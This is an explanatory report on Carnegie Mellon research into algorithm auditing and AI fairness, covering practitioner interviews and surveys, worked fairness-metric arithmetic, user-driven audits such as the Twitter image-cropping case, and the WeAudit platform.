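# Carnegie Mellon research on algorithm auditing and what practitioners need to make AI fairer

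## The researchers, their questions and the terms they use

The Human-Computer Interaction Institute is part of the School of Computer Science at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Human-computer interaction is the study of how people use computers and how to design systems that work well for them. Since 2019 several of the institute's researchers have used its methods to study harmful behaviour in AI systems, such as software that favours men for jobs or mishears people with certain accents. Computer scientists working on these problems had mostly looked for statistical definitions of fairness and algorithms that satisfy them. The Carnegie Mellon researchers ask who notices that a system is doing harm and who gets a say in what happens next. They have studied these questions with product teams in companies, ordinary users, public agencies and the people those agencies serve.

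### Who they are and where they work now

The work with companies began with *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, for which Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019) asked practitioners what would help them make their products fairer. In this literature, a practitioner is anyone on a team that builds products or services with machine learning (software that learns patterns from examples), including product managers and designers as well as engineers. Kenneth Holstein, the first author, was a summer intern at Microsoft Research when the research began. His four co-authors, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, Hal Daumé III, Miroslav Dudík and Hanna Wallach, all worked there, Daumé jointly with the University of Maryland. By authorship, the paper is mostly a Microsoft Research study, and Microsoft builds the kind of product in question. That is relevant when weighing the results, though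 people inside the industry can probably also reach teams that would turn an outsider away.

Holstein was later an assistant professor at the institute and directed its CoALA Lab, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Ken Holstein*. He now teaches human-computer interaction at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, and still advises one doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon. A good part of the group has also left recently. EPFL's *Ken Holstein* lists five students who completed their doctorates in 2026. Wesley Hanwen Deng went to Microsoft Research and Alicia DeVrio to a tenure-track post at Georgia Tech. Anna Kawakami, the first author of much of the group's research on child welfare, joined the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST. Luke Guerdan went to the language-learning company Duolingo and Frederic Gmeiner to Microsoft.

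Motahhare Eslami studies how users of algorithmic systems can hold those systems to account, with particular attention to marginalised communities. She is an assistant professor jointly appointed in the institute and the university's Software and Societal Systems Department, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Motahhare Eslami*. With Deng, Holstein and Jason Hong, she is developing WeAudit, a platform where people without technical training compare the outputs of generative AI systems and report what looks harmful to them. The Block Center's profile of the project, *Supporting Participatory AI Auditing of Generative AI Systems*, compares WeAudit's planned payments to the "bug bounties" that technology companies offer people who find security flaws.

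Hong Shen has a background in communications and public policy as well as computing. Seoul National University lists her as an assistant research professor at the Carnegie Mellon institute, and Carnegie Mellon University lists papers of hers from as recently as May 2026. She was co-first author of the paper that proposed everyday algorithm auditing. In 2023 she and her collaborators started CommunityAI, a project on AI in social services. The project has produced a set of AI Failure Cards, which describe realistic failures, such as a wrong decision about who is eligible for a benefit. Social workers and community members use the cards to discuss how such a failure would show up in their own work, according to the Block Center's *CommunityAI*.

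Haiyi Zhu earned her doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2015, taught at the University of Minnesota and came back in 2019. She has held tenure as an associate professor since July 2025, according to her *Curriculum Vitae* (Zhu, 2026). Much of her early research was about Wikipedia and other online communities, where volunteers have to agree on rules. She later studied, often with Holstein, the algorithms that agencies use in child welfare and homeless services. According to her website, she is on sabbatical at Aalborg University in Denmark from August to December 2026.

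Zhu's list of grants shows that companies fund some of the research on how companies should behave. The grants total $12.8 million, though nearly half of that is a single $6 million award from the company Teleperformance for a research centre on AI and human work. Among the grants closer to fairness, just over $1 million came from a programme that the US National Science Foundation ran with Amazon. Meta gave $100,000 for a tool to study how well fairness algorithms deal with particular kinds of bias. The consultancy PwC gave about $350,000 for a project, led by Holstein, on responsible practice at the earliest stages of AI development. Community projects receive less. The Block Center, a Carnegie Mellon research centre on technology and society, gave $40,000 for work on letting communities evaluate the AI systems that affect them.

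### What counts as an algorithm audit

An algorithm audit is repeated testing of a system's outputs to learn whether it behaves harmfully. Social scientists have long run "audit studies" of housing and employment. In a housing study, for example, two applicants who differ only in race ask the same landlord about the same flat. One refusal proves little because the landlord may have had another reason, but a pattern across hundreds of landlords is hard to explain without discrimination. Algorithm audits follow the same logic, with queries or accounts in place of applicants.

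Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021), in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, summarise a taxonomy by Christian Sandvig and colleagues, who divided audits into five types according to how the auditor gets the evidence:

- In a code audit, the auditor examines the system's source code and design, which normally requires secure access to both.
- In a noninvasive user audit, the auditor asks users about their experiences, for instance in a survey, and infers from the answers how the system works.
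- In a scraping audit, the auditor sends the system many queries and compares its responses under different conditions.
- In a sock puppet audit, the auditor creates fake accounts with chosen characteristics or habits and compares how the system treats them.
- In a crowdsourced audit, the auditor hires people, often through an online marketplace such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, to carry out small testing tasks.

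Code audits and noninvasive user audits fit the definition above only loosely, since neither reading code nor surveying users tests outputs directly. Researchers also combine the types. Shen and colleagues cite a study in which Hannak and colleagues used both web scraping and hired testers to look for price discrimination on shopping sites. Audits also differ in who conducts them. Outside researchers, journalists and regulators audit systems already in use, while a company's own team can audit a system before release and has access to its code and data.

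Of the five types, the crowdsourced audit looks most like everyday algorithm auditing, because in both a large number of non-experts try out a system. But in a crowdsourced audit a researcher decides what to test, while in everyday auditing the users decide as they go along, starting from something that happened to them. For example, to audit a phone app that turns speech into text, a researcher might pay 200 people to read the same twenty sentences aloud and send in the results. The researcher chooses the sentences, each person works alone, and most of them may not have used the app before or know what the study is for. An everyday audit of the same app might start when a woman notices that it keeps getting her surname wrong. She posts a screenshot, and strangers reply with their own surnames. Somebody suggests that the trouble is with names from one language, and somebody else finds a counterexample.

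Shen and colleagues call that second process everyday algorithm auditing, in which users notice, test and question harmful behaviour during ordinary use. They don't need to know how the algorithm works. An audit can only find problems that somebody thought to look for, and a researcher who has never had an unusual surname may not think to test surnames. But the researcher has less control over an everyday audit. In the crowdsourced version, every speaker reads the same sentences, so the researcher can compare speakers directly, whereas in the everyday version the evidence is whatever people happened to post.

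Much auditing falls between the two. A company or university organises it, but users keep some freedom to choose their own tests, as in WeAudit. User-engaged auditing means any audit in which users do part of the testing, whoever organises it, so it includes everyday audits. It overlaps with red-teaming, a term borrowed from military exercises and computer security. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail so that its developers can fix the failures. A red team may consist of specialists, ordinary users or both.

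### Two kinds of harm, and a way to measure a gap

Fairness researchers commonly separate allocative from representational harm. Allocative harm is the unfair distribution of opportunities, resources or information. A hiring system that is more likely to recommend applicants of one race or age group does allocative harm to the others, who lose a chance at a job. Representational harm is depicting a group in a demeaning or stereotyped way, or leaving it out. Holstein and colleagues give the example of image-captioning software that labels female doctors as nurses. Such a caption repeats an old assumption about who can be a doctor, even if nobody loses a job because of it. One system can do both kinds of harm, for instance if an employer used those captions to sort job applicants' photographs.

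A fairness metric is a number that compares how a system treats different groups. The simplest is a gap in error rates. Suppose the makers of the imaginary speech app test it on one recording from each of 2,000 people, of whom 1,000 grew up speaking English and 1,000 learned it later. The app makes an error on 50 recordings from the first group and on 120 from the second. The error rates are

50 ÷ 1,000 = 5% and 120 ÷ 1,000 = 12%,

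and the gap between them is 7 percentage points. If the makers had set themselves a limit of, say, 2 points, the app would fail.

Nobody can compute that gap without knowing who belongs to which group. Without information about first languages, the only available result is the overall error rate of 8.5%, or 170 errors in 2,000 recordings. An app that made 85 errors in each group would have the same overall rate but no gap.

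Guessing people's groups, perhaps from their names, only partly solves the problem. Suppose the guess is right for 80% of the speakers in each group, and the misclassified speakers are otherwise typical of their real group. The 1,000 people whom the makers guess to be native speakers then include 800 native speakers and 200 non-native speakers. They account for 40 + 24 = 64 errors, a rate of 6.4%. The people in the other guessed group account for 96 + 10 = 106 errors, or 10.6%. The measured gap is now 4.2 points, although the app treats everyone as it did before. The gap would shrink further with a less accurate guess, and would disappear at 50% accuracy, which is no better than a coin toss.

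Even with perfect information, someone has to choose which groups to compare. The same 2,000 recordings might show no gap if they were sorted by age instead of first language. The metric also doesn't show why the gap exists or how large a gap is acceptable, and it is better at measuring some harms than others. An error rate can show that captions are wrong more often for female doctors than for male ones. It is less useful for a program that writes stories in which every nurse is a woman, because no single story contains a mistake and the stereotype appears only across many of them. Someone could count the female nurses, but they would still have to decide what the right proportion is.

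Everyday audits also can't produce error rates to compare between groups. Users share the app's failures online, but nobody knows how many other people tried it, got a correct result and said nothing. Screenshots can show that a failure happens and suggest whom it affects, and a team with access to the system can then measure how often it happens.

### Three kinds of evidence

Researchers study product teams through interviews and surveys, asking practitioners what they do about fairness, what gets in their way and what help they would like. In an interview, practitioners can describe problems the researchers had not thought of, and a survey can then indicate how many others recognise those problems. Both methods depend on what people are able and willing to tell the researchers.

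The evidence about users comes from case studies and experiments. A case study reconstructs past events, so it can show how a group of users came across a system's harmful behaviour and what they did about it. Case studies are a poor guide to how often users succeed, because researchers tend to hear of the audits that attracted attention. Experiments can be a better guide, because the researcher gives people a system to examine and records what they find, including when they find nothing.

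The research on public agencies relies on fieldwork and design workshops. Much of it concerns the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a risk score that staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see when they screen calls about possible child maltreatment. Through fieldwork, observing and interviewing people where they work, researchers can learn how staff use such a score when making decisions. The workshops are a form of co-design, in which the people who will use a system or be affected by it help shape it. Researchers can learn from them what those people would change about an algorithm and whether they want the agency to use one at all.

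## Interviews and surveys: what product teams need to make AI fairer

Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at 10 major companies, then anonymously surveyed 267 practitioners. The interviewees worked on products including chatbots, search engines, speech and translation software, image recognition and tutoring programs. The research predates ChatGPT, so the survey percentages describe an industry that has since changed a great deal. But many of the interviewees' complaints have come up again in recent interviews with people who test generative AI.

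### Questions for an oracle

The researchers began with six half-hour interviews with product managers. They left the word "fairness" undefined unless a manager asked, because they wanted to hear what it might mean for each product. They then interviewed 29 people in a wider range of jobs for 40 to 60 minutes each, and went through each stage of product development with them, from collecting data to fixing problems.

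At each stage, the interviewee recalled a real episode, such as the discovery of a fairness problem, and explained how the team had dealt with it. The researchers then asked the interviewee to imagine going back to that moment with a magical oracle that could answer any question. The interviewee said what they would ask it and whether the team now had any way of answering that question.

People who are asked which tools they want may name only those they think possible, so the researchers used the oracle to avoid that limit. A manager working on translation software wanted the oracle to confirm that a problem was severe and supply a hundred more examples of it. A single customer complaint might be a one-off, and it was hard to persuade colleagues to spend time on it. For the survey, the researchers turned the main themes of the interviews into multiple-choice questions, with space for comments.

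### What the teams were struggling with

Most interviewees said their teams looked first to the training data (the examples a system learns from), whereas academic researchers had mostly taken the data as given and tried to correct the model. An engineer working on essay-scoring software explained that it needed examples of high-scoring essays by African American students to score that group fairly, but the team had very few. Finding more was expensive because someone had to read each essay to know whether it deserved a high mark. Teams also struggled to judge how much extra data would be enough. One developer of image-captioning software said that first estimates were often wrong and that it could take two weeks to find out.

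A team can only collect data about groups it has thought of. Customers complained that one captioning system recognised celebrities from some countries but routinely misidentified those from others. The developer knew what Beyoncé looked like but would not have recognised a star from Taiwan, so even adding the right photographs was difficult. Testing before release often missed such problems. A chatbot researcher said the team could bring in only eight or ten people at a time. In the survey, 51% said it was "very" or "extremely" accurate that their teams often discovered serious problems only after release.

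Few teams measured fairness routinely. Of the respondents asked, 23% said it was at least "very accurate" that their team had fairness metrics, and 20% said the same of automated tests. Some interviewees had searched the research literature for metrics but found little they could use, because much of it dealt with allocative harm, while search engines and captioning software often cause representational harm.

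Even a team with a suitable metric might not know which demographic groups its users belonged to. School policies and US privacy law typically stopped tutoring companies from recording individual pupils' race or gender. One interviewee pointed out that figures for a whole school were a poor substitute, because perhaps only the gifted or remedial pupils used the product. A team working on automated hiring built a program that guessed people's sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, but found it buggy and decided against using it. Of the survey respondents asked, 70% said that tools for auditing without individual demographics would be at least very useful.

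For some products, testing the model on its own was not enough. An image search for "CEO" returned mostly pictures of white men, and the search team tried ways to change that. In user studies, many people objected to the company "manipulating" the results, because they saw image search as an objective view of society. The team had to consider users' expectations as well as the algorithm's results. With chatbots, a harmful reply may appear only after a particular series of messages. One interviewee wanted to simulate whole conversations and have software pick out the risky patterns.

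Teams also worried that a fix would break something else. A developer recalled changes that improved the team's metrics but made the product worse for some users in subtle ways that they noticed. Several teams therefore preferred small patches, such as blocking a particular output, though the blocking sometimes harmed other groups. Occasionally it was easier to redesign the product, as when a team whose captioning software labelled female doctors as nurses replaced both words with "healthcare professional". In the survey, 71% said help in foreseeing side effects would be at least very useful.

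Finally, the people who label the data can be biased. The essay-scoring software learned from marks given by human scorers, and the team suspected that irrelevant features of an essay affected those marks. The engineer suggested slipping in artificial essays with the same content but written in the styles of different groups, to see whether the marks changed. If they did, a model that reproduced the human marks perfectly would still be unfair.

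### How many people the percentages describe

Holstein and colleagues used branching questions, so that people saw a follow-up question only if it applied to them. This spares respondents irrelevant questions, but some of the percentages describe very few people. For example, 73% of those whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem said they had collected more training data. Only 21% of the 267 respondents were on such teams:

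267 × 0.21 ≈ 56 people, and 56 × 0.73 ≈ 41 people.

Those 41 people are about 15% of the whole sample. The other 226 include some who had tried different fixes, but most of them never saw the question. Even if the 56 had been a random sample of such practitioners, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way. The same arithmetic gives approximate numbers for other questions:

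| What respondents reported about their team | People asked | Share who said so | Number who said so | Share of all 267 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considers fairness when collecting or selecting data | 174 | 58% | 101 | 38% |
| Has found a possible fairness problem | 168 | 49% | 82 | 31% |
| Tries at least sometimes to reduce bias in labelling | 85 | 69% | 59 | 22% |
| Has fairness metrics | 69 | 23% | 16 | 6% |
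| Runs automated fairness tests | 69 | 20% | 14 | 5% |

In the survey, 82 people reported finding a problem and 56 reported trying to fix one. Some of the difference may be people who left the survey partway through, so it doesn't necessarily mean that about a third of the teams that found a problem did nothing about it. The 71% who wanted help with side effects probably also come from a small group, at most 82 people, because only people whose teams had found a problem got the questions about fixing one.

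The ratings of possible tools don't help much in deciding what to build first. In the ratings Holstein and colleagues report, between 52% and 71% of those asked called each kind of help very or extremely useful. Respondents could call any hypothetical tool useful without giving anything up, so asking which one they would give up a week's work for might have distinguished the tools better.

Both the interviews and the survey used snowball sampling, in which participants pass the invitation on to people they know. For the interviews, the researchers also looked for news stories about biased products and contacted the teams responsible. Those teams had relevant experience, but they were probably unusual. Many interviewees had put a lot of time into fairness, sometimes without support from their managers. Other people refused to take part because they feared leaks to the press or the loss of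 trade secrets.

As the researchers acknowledge, the results mostly describe the obstacles facing people who are already trying to make AI fairer. People who have never thought about fairness may need instruction from a manager more than a better metric. Even among people willing to answer a survey about fairness, only 21% said their team gave it "a lot" or "a great deal" of priority, and 36% said their team gave it none.

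### Giving practitioners the metrics

By 2022, practitioners could download fairness metrics for free. IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit offered more than 70 metrics and nine methods for reducing bias. Microsoft Research had started a similar toolkit, Fairlearn. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) watched 11 industry practitioners try out these toolkits. All 11 had encountered fairness problems at work, but none had used a fairness toolkit before.

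Each participant first built a model to predict which pupils needed extra tutoring, using records of about 650 pupils at Portuguese secondary schools. In an hour-long interview, they then explored both toolkits and applied one of them while thinking aloud. Nine assumed that a pupil's sex was sensitive information, and seven of the nine tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such information. This often fails because other information can stand in for what is missing, a possibility none of the seven considered. For instance, if girls and boys at a school tended to choose different subjects, a model could still treat them differently based on subject choice.

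The toolkits also influenced what people chose to predict. Seven participants had set out to predict a number, such as a grade, but five of them switched to sorting pupils into categories when they saw that the toolkits supported this better. The change could matter to a school deciding who gets tutoring. With predicted grades, it can start with the weakest pupils and continue until the money runs out, whereas a yes-or-no prediction requires someone to choose a cut-off.

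Most participants copied example code from the toolkit's instructions. Only one tried to reason through what the choice of metric or sensitive feature would mean. The time limit may have encouraged this, though 14 of the 24 people who answered the last question of an accompanying survey said they would look for the fastest solution at work too. Most of the 71 people who started the survey had dropped out by then.

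Deng and colleagues observed beginners, so people who use these toolkits every week may well do better. But many teams had nobody to teach beginners. Only 5 of 31 survey respondents said their organisation had a defined process for dealing with fairness. A toolkit with dozens of metrics solves the shortage that interviewees described in 2019, but users still have to know which metric suits their problem.

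### Asking users to do some of the testing

Toolkits are also little help with blind spots, because someone has to specify which groups to compare. Some companies therefore tried user-engaged auditing, which means asking users to test their AI products. For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2023), Deng, Guo and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners at 9 companies who had done this. Eleven of them also joined co-design sessions, where they revised drafts of the report they would like to receive from users and compared a procedure run by developers with one run by users. All 12 were in the United States, mostly at large companies, and all cared about AI fairness.

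Teams had trouble deciding whom to recruit. A team working on image search tried to list the relevant combinations of identities and, in one member's words, "the demographics just blew up into a billion different categories". Teams that knew whom they wanted often couldn't reach them. One US company with few Asian employees wanted people from Japan and Korea to judge labels for the sea between the two countries, which disagree about its name. Six of the 12 practitioners relied heavily on personal contacts or existing relationships with users, which tends to bring in people the company already knows about.

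After recruiting users, teams had to decide how much guidance to give them. Users with too little guidance misunderstood the task or wrote reports too vague to act on, but too much might lead them to look only where the developers would have looked anyway. For example, a tester asked whether an answer is biased against women might miss an insult to older people. One practitioner suggested giving users a list of types of harm, but didn't know what it would contain for the team's own product.

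Combining the reports raised another problem. Companies often pay several people to label the same item and accept the majority's answer, assuming that anyone who disagrees made a mistake. In an audit, the person who disagrees may be the only one who understood what was wrong. Suppose 100 people judge a joke written by a chatbot, and five of them belong to the group it mocks. Four of those five call it offensive, as do two of the other 95. The joke passes by 94 votes to 6. Counting the two groups separately shows that 80% of the mocked group objected, compared with about 2% of everyone else.

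All 12 practitioners described privacy or legal obstacles to collecting the demographic information needed to count objections separately for each group. Five people are also too few for a reliable percentage. A team could read the written explanations of everyone who objected, but one practitioner wondered how to find the valuable ones among thousands of reports.

Users' reports could also fail to change anything inside the company. All 12 practitioners said they needed clear numbers to convince managers or colleagues. A product manager told one practitioner, who could offer only "a complex story", that this was "distracting and counterproductive". The same practitioner said data scientists wanted large-scale evidence before they would approve a study with a new community, but that evidence didn't exist because nobody had studied the community.

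Half of the practitioners worried about publicity. At one company, users had found the worst outputs they could and posted them on social media instead of reporting them. Eight said their companies would prioritize some users' complaints over others. One practitioner admitted that if a large group from a major research institute and one person from a community college both complained, the business team would put the institute first.

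### What had changed by 2026

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. Holstein and two of his 2019 co-authors helped write the review, so they were partly assessing their own work.

Some of the needs reported in 2019 have been at least partly met. In the early studies, many practitioners had never tested for fairness, and those who had usually improvised. Since 2023, many have described established procedures, regular use of fairness toolkits and colleagues whose job is this work. For example, one of the four practitioners in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) is in charge of red-teaming protocols, and another rates the severity of reported failures. More companies also ask users to help with testing, though usually late in development, after the main features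 are settled.

The size of the improvement is hard to judge because most of the studies interviewed different volunteers at different companies. Emmanuelle Vaast made a better comparison by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. According to Deng and colleagues, the practitioners saw a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Marie Oldfield compared her 2024 survey with the one from 2019 and found that a larger share of respondents considered fairness important, but the samples and designs differed. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) warns that its interviewees, mostly from teams of 4 to 12 people, may have overstated what they do because people like to be seen to support fairness.

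Other needs have hardly changed. Of the 161 studies, more than 120 reported that practitioners lacked expertise or training, and more than 120 reported that companies put other development work first. More than 100 found that guidelines and tools were too general for the product at hand. These are counts of papers, and researchers who look for obstacles usually find some, but the complaints come from many countries and kinds of company. Practitioners also still lack help at the beginning of a project, according to Yildirim and colleagues' interviews with 31 industry professionals, which *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) summarises. Restrictions on demographic data remain a problem too.

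Researchers know less about teams that work on generative AI. Deng and colleagues found that most of the studies they reviewed did not focus on it, and they call for research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues took one of the closer looks so far in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025). In the summer of 2024, they interviewed 12 people who evaluated products built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

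In 2019, teams complained that they couldn't find metrics for representational harm. By 2024 there were many public datasets and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions with a scoring method), but no more than two of the 12 had used any one of them. All 12 had rejected some because they didn't fit the product. One team, for example, needed tests set in a workplace. Another practitioner opened a dataset meant to reveal gender bias and found that many of the examples merely contained words about gender. Several didn't know how to interpret a score because they had no guidance on what score indicated a problem.

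Half of the 12 were uncomfortable using public benchmarks or datasets under any circumstances. Developers of language models seldom disclose their training data, so a model may do well on a public test because it has already seen the questions. This complicates a 2019 suggestion by Holstein and colleagues that teams could pool their knowledge in shared test sets, since later models may learn the answers once a set is published.

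Harvey and colleagues also struggled to find practitioners to interview. They sent unsolicited emails to 73 and got one interview. Many declined because of confidentiality agreements, and those who agreed may have had more trouble than most.

Another new difficulty is that different companies often build different parts of a product. A company may build a chatbot on a model it bought access to, without knowing how the developer trained or designed it. The developer may have no data on the people who use the chatbot. Deng and colleagues point out that each company then lacks information it would need for a proper audit.

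Generative systems can also refuse to answer, which makes even a simple error rate misleading. Suppose two groups each ask a chatbot 100 medical questions. It answers 90 from the first group and 60 from the second, and 10% of its answers to each group are wrong. If evaluators leave out the refusals, the error rates are equal, but the first group received 81 correct answers and the second received 54. *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (2026) therefore recommends reporting refusal rates for each group. It also proposes a "Fairness Card" for every generative system, on which evaluators would state the prompts they used, the groups they compared and whether they counted refusals.

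## Case studies and user experiments: how users find harmful behaviour

Companies have trouble recruiting users to test their AI products, but users have found some of the best-known failures on their own. Shen and colleagues collected 15 such cases for the paper that introduced everyday algorithm auditing. They started with famous cases they already knew and searched news sites and social media for more. They then studied four closely, two about how Twitter cropped photographs and two about how websites handled ratings.

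### How Twitter users tested a cropping algorithm

In 2020, Twitter (now X) often showed only part of a photograph in the preview of a tweet. A machine learning model predicted where people were most likely to look, and the software cropped the picture around that spot. That September, a researcher named Colin Madland tweeted that the video-call service Zoom had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face and had erased it from the call. Madland, who has lighter skin, posted a screenshot of the two of them side by side, and Twitter's preview showed only him.

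Madland flipped the screenshot and posted it again in case the software favoured one side of the picture, but the preview still showed him. Other users then made their own test images. One put the politicians Mitch McConnell, who is white, and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long picture, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. It still showed him when McConnell's red tie and Obama's blue one were swapped, in case the colour mattered. Users also varied the background, the contrast and the number of faces, and some tried cartoon characters and dogs. A Twitter engineer joined in to explain that the cropping didn't use facial recognition.

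Each of these tests ruled out one innocent explanation. But flipping a picture or changing a tie leaves the same two faces, so the McConnell test could show only that the software selected one man's photograph over the other's. Testing whether it favoured white people in general would take many pairs of faces.

Twitter had done a test of that kind. In *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come*, the company described comparing each pair of demographic groups 200 times, and said its analyses so far had shown no racial or gender bias. It still promised to rely less on automatic cropping and to do more testing. A test of that size can easily miss a moderate bias. If the software had no preference, each group would win about half of the 200 comparisons, with a margin of error of

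1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.07, or 7 percentage points.

A group that really won 54% of the time would therefore usually escape notice.

In May 2021, Twitter announced the results of a fuller analysis in *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021). The technical paper, *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), reports "systematic disparities in cropping". Saint-Vil (2021) writes in *Twitter reveals image-cropping algorithm was biased toward white people and women* that the software favoured both groups. The users were right about the direction of the racial bias, although a few striking pairs of photographs could not have shown its size. In *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, outside researchers later tested cropping software from Twitter, Google and Apple on grids of three faces and also found racial and gender biases.

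The result on gender doesn't address what users had complained about, because software can favour women over men and still crop the women badly. In January 2019, a news site tweeted a picture of two men and two women, and the preview cut off both women's heads and centred on their chests. Hardly anyone joined in testing this complaint, although the person who raised it had about as many followers as Madland. Shen and colleagues don't settle on a reason, but suggest that the Black Lives Matter movement had made people more alert to racial bias by 2020, or that the racial tests were easier to copy and adapt.

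Twitter also launched a "bias bounty" in 2021, inviting the public to look for harmful biases in its cropping algorithm. Participants could build on what users had already noticed, but they generally needed technical skills that most of those users lacked.

### From first sighting to repair

Shen and colleagues divide an everyday audit into four phases. The first is initiation, when someone comes across a problem, as Madland did. The second is awareness raising, when people share the discovery and others join in. The third is hypothesising and testing, and the fourth is remediation, which may mean press coverage, legal action or a change to the product. An audit can stop at any point or return to an earlier phase. The 2019 complaint about women's heads barely reached testing.

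Fixes don't always last. Google announced in 2020 that it had fixed gender stereotypes in its translation software, but users found the same problem in other languages the following year. Users sometimes try to fix problems themselves. When TikTok users concluded that the app's recommendations were suppressing videos by LGBTQ+ people and people of colour, some watched and commented on those videos to spread them further.

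From about 2011, small business owners suspected that the review site Yelp hid their good reviews if they refused to buy advertising. They discussed this on Yelp's own forums, where some people suggested that the software might instead be filtering out reviewers who looked fake, for instance because they had no profile picture. Shen and colleagues write that almost 700 lawsuits followed, but the article they cite is titled "Read nearly 700 FTC complaints regarding Yelp", so the number probably refers to complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency. The lawsuits that did go ahead failed, and nobody proved the bias.

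On Booking.com, guests who gave a hotel the lowest mark in every category expected an overall score of 0 or 1 out of 10, but the site gave the hotel 2.5. Guests had no forum, so they warned each other in the text of their reviews. A researcher later confirmed with a formal audit that they were right, but the case attracted little publicity. Booking.com eventually lowered the minimum to 1 and let guests choose the overall score themselves.

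The business owners had their livelihoods at stake and a place to organise, which may explain why they attracted more attention. Their claim was also much harder to prove than that of Booking.com guests, who knew what marks they had given and could see the resulting score. A restaurant owner could see that a review had vanished but not why, and would have had to compare many similar businesses that did and didn't advertise to test whether advertising made a difference.

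Shen and colleagues also distinguish between instance-based and comparison-based auditing. In an instance-based audit, a single output is enough to justify a fix. When Google Photos labelled a programmer's Black friends "gorillas", nobody needed to know whether it made the same mistake with white people. A comparison-based audit needs evidence of a pattern. When the researcher Latanya Sweeney searched for her own name on Google and saw advertisements suggesting she had an arrest record, she had to search for many other names to find out whether Black-sounding ones attracted such advertisements more often. Users can do an instance-based audit with a screenshot, but they may need help with statistics for a comparison-based one.

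Prominent cases are a poor guide to how often users succeed. The people in these cases were also less ordinary than the word "everyday" suggests. In Shen and colleagues' descriptions, nine of the 15 cases began with a researcher, programmer, engineer or technology entrepreneur.

### What 23 people found in two weeks

To study how a wider range of people find harmful behaviour, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, recruited 23 users aged 20 to 64. (Alicia DeVos now publishes as Alicia DeVrio.) Each participant first spent an hour searching Google Images while thinking aloud. The researchers assigned searches they expected to return stereotyped images, such as pictures of a librarian or a wedding, and then let participants choose their own. For the next 14 days, participants kept a diary of possible harms they came across online, and the researchers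 paid them $5 for each of up to six reports. Finally, some participants discussed a selection of the reports in four workshops.

Participants relied on personal experience for much of their searching. One who described herself as plus-size noticed that the results for "group of people" lacked larger bodies. Another, who studied computer science, expected a search for computer scientists to return mostly men. Participants also drew on the experiences of people close to them, and on films and the news. One searched for "gamer" because her partner played video games and they had talked about how few women were in that community.

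Experience also affected what people thought they had found. Some participants expected a bias, searched for it and concluded, on little or no evidence, that they had been right. Of two people who searched for "beautiful woman", one thought that every race was represented and the other saw no variety in skin tone. Seven participants trusted the search results enough to draw conclusions about the world from them. One saw many women and few men in the results for a job, and supposed that mostly women did it.

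The diaries produced 160 reports from 22 people. Participants came across 74 of the problems in everyday use and found the other 86 by actively looking. While 126 reports explained why the behaviour was harmful, only 84 gave evidence or even a suggestion that an algorithm was involved, and 77, slightly under half, did both. The paper's introduction nevertheless calls all 160 "evidence-supported". The researchers had encouraged people to send in cases they were unsure about, so the other reports weren't necessarily mistakes, but a company that received them would have a lot to check.

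Working in groups helped participants see what they didn't know. In one workshop, they considered a complaint that YouTube's recommendations about game design were aimed at men. They asked about the user's age, gender and search history, and whether the browser had been in private mode, but the report didn't include this information. DeVos and colleagues didn't ask experts to search the same systems, so the study can't show whether users found things that experts would have missed.

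### WeAudit

In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to get better reports by giving users more structure. They designed the platform after studies with 11 users and seven industry practitioners. It organises an audit into two loops, Investigate and Deliberate, with six activities between them. In the first loop, a user explores different prompts and inspects what the AI system produces. In the second, users discuss and verify each other's findings. Reflecting on a possible harm and reporting it belong to both loops, because a report completes one person's investigation and gives others something to discuss. After the discussion, users may go back and try new prompts.

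They tested a version for auditing Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from written descriptions. Users can place the results of two prompts side by side, look back through their earlier attempts and read examples of past audits. In the report form, they describe what they saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the pictures would look like if the problem were fixed.

In the main trial, 45 students at a US university used the platform for 40 minutes and could then comment on one another's reports for three weeks. They submitted 164 reports, 74% of which compared different prompts. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until comparing them with those of "Indian people", which were noticeably better in quality. Seventeen students left comments. Several of the most active commenters had written only one or two reports, and one said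 they enjoyed the discussion more than the auditing.

The students still tended to focus on race and gender, which accounted for 141 of the 205 tags they used to name the groups affected. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* reports that race and gender have also been among the most common findings when teenagers audit generative AI. WeAudit showed students which topics others had neglected, and 12 of the 45 said this had nudged them towards those topics, but coverage remained very uneven. Students who read more of the example audits reported more problems for each prompt they tried (a correlation of 0.77). They also often submitted close variations on the examples, so some of the additional reports may have been imitation.

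To check the reports, Deng and colleagues hired 84 people online. On average, about 80% of those checking a report said they could understand why the writer found the output harmful, though this doesn't mean they agreed. In a few cases, every member of the research team understood the complaint but most of the checkers didn't. The researchers suspect that the people who wrote those reports belonged to groups with few members among the checkers, a problem companies also face when they settle such questions by majority vote.

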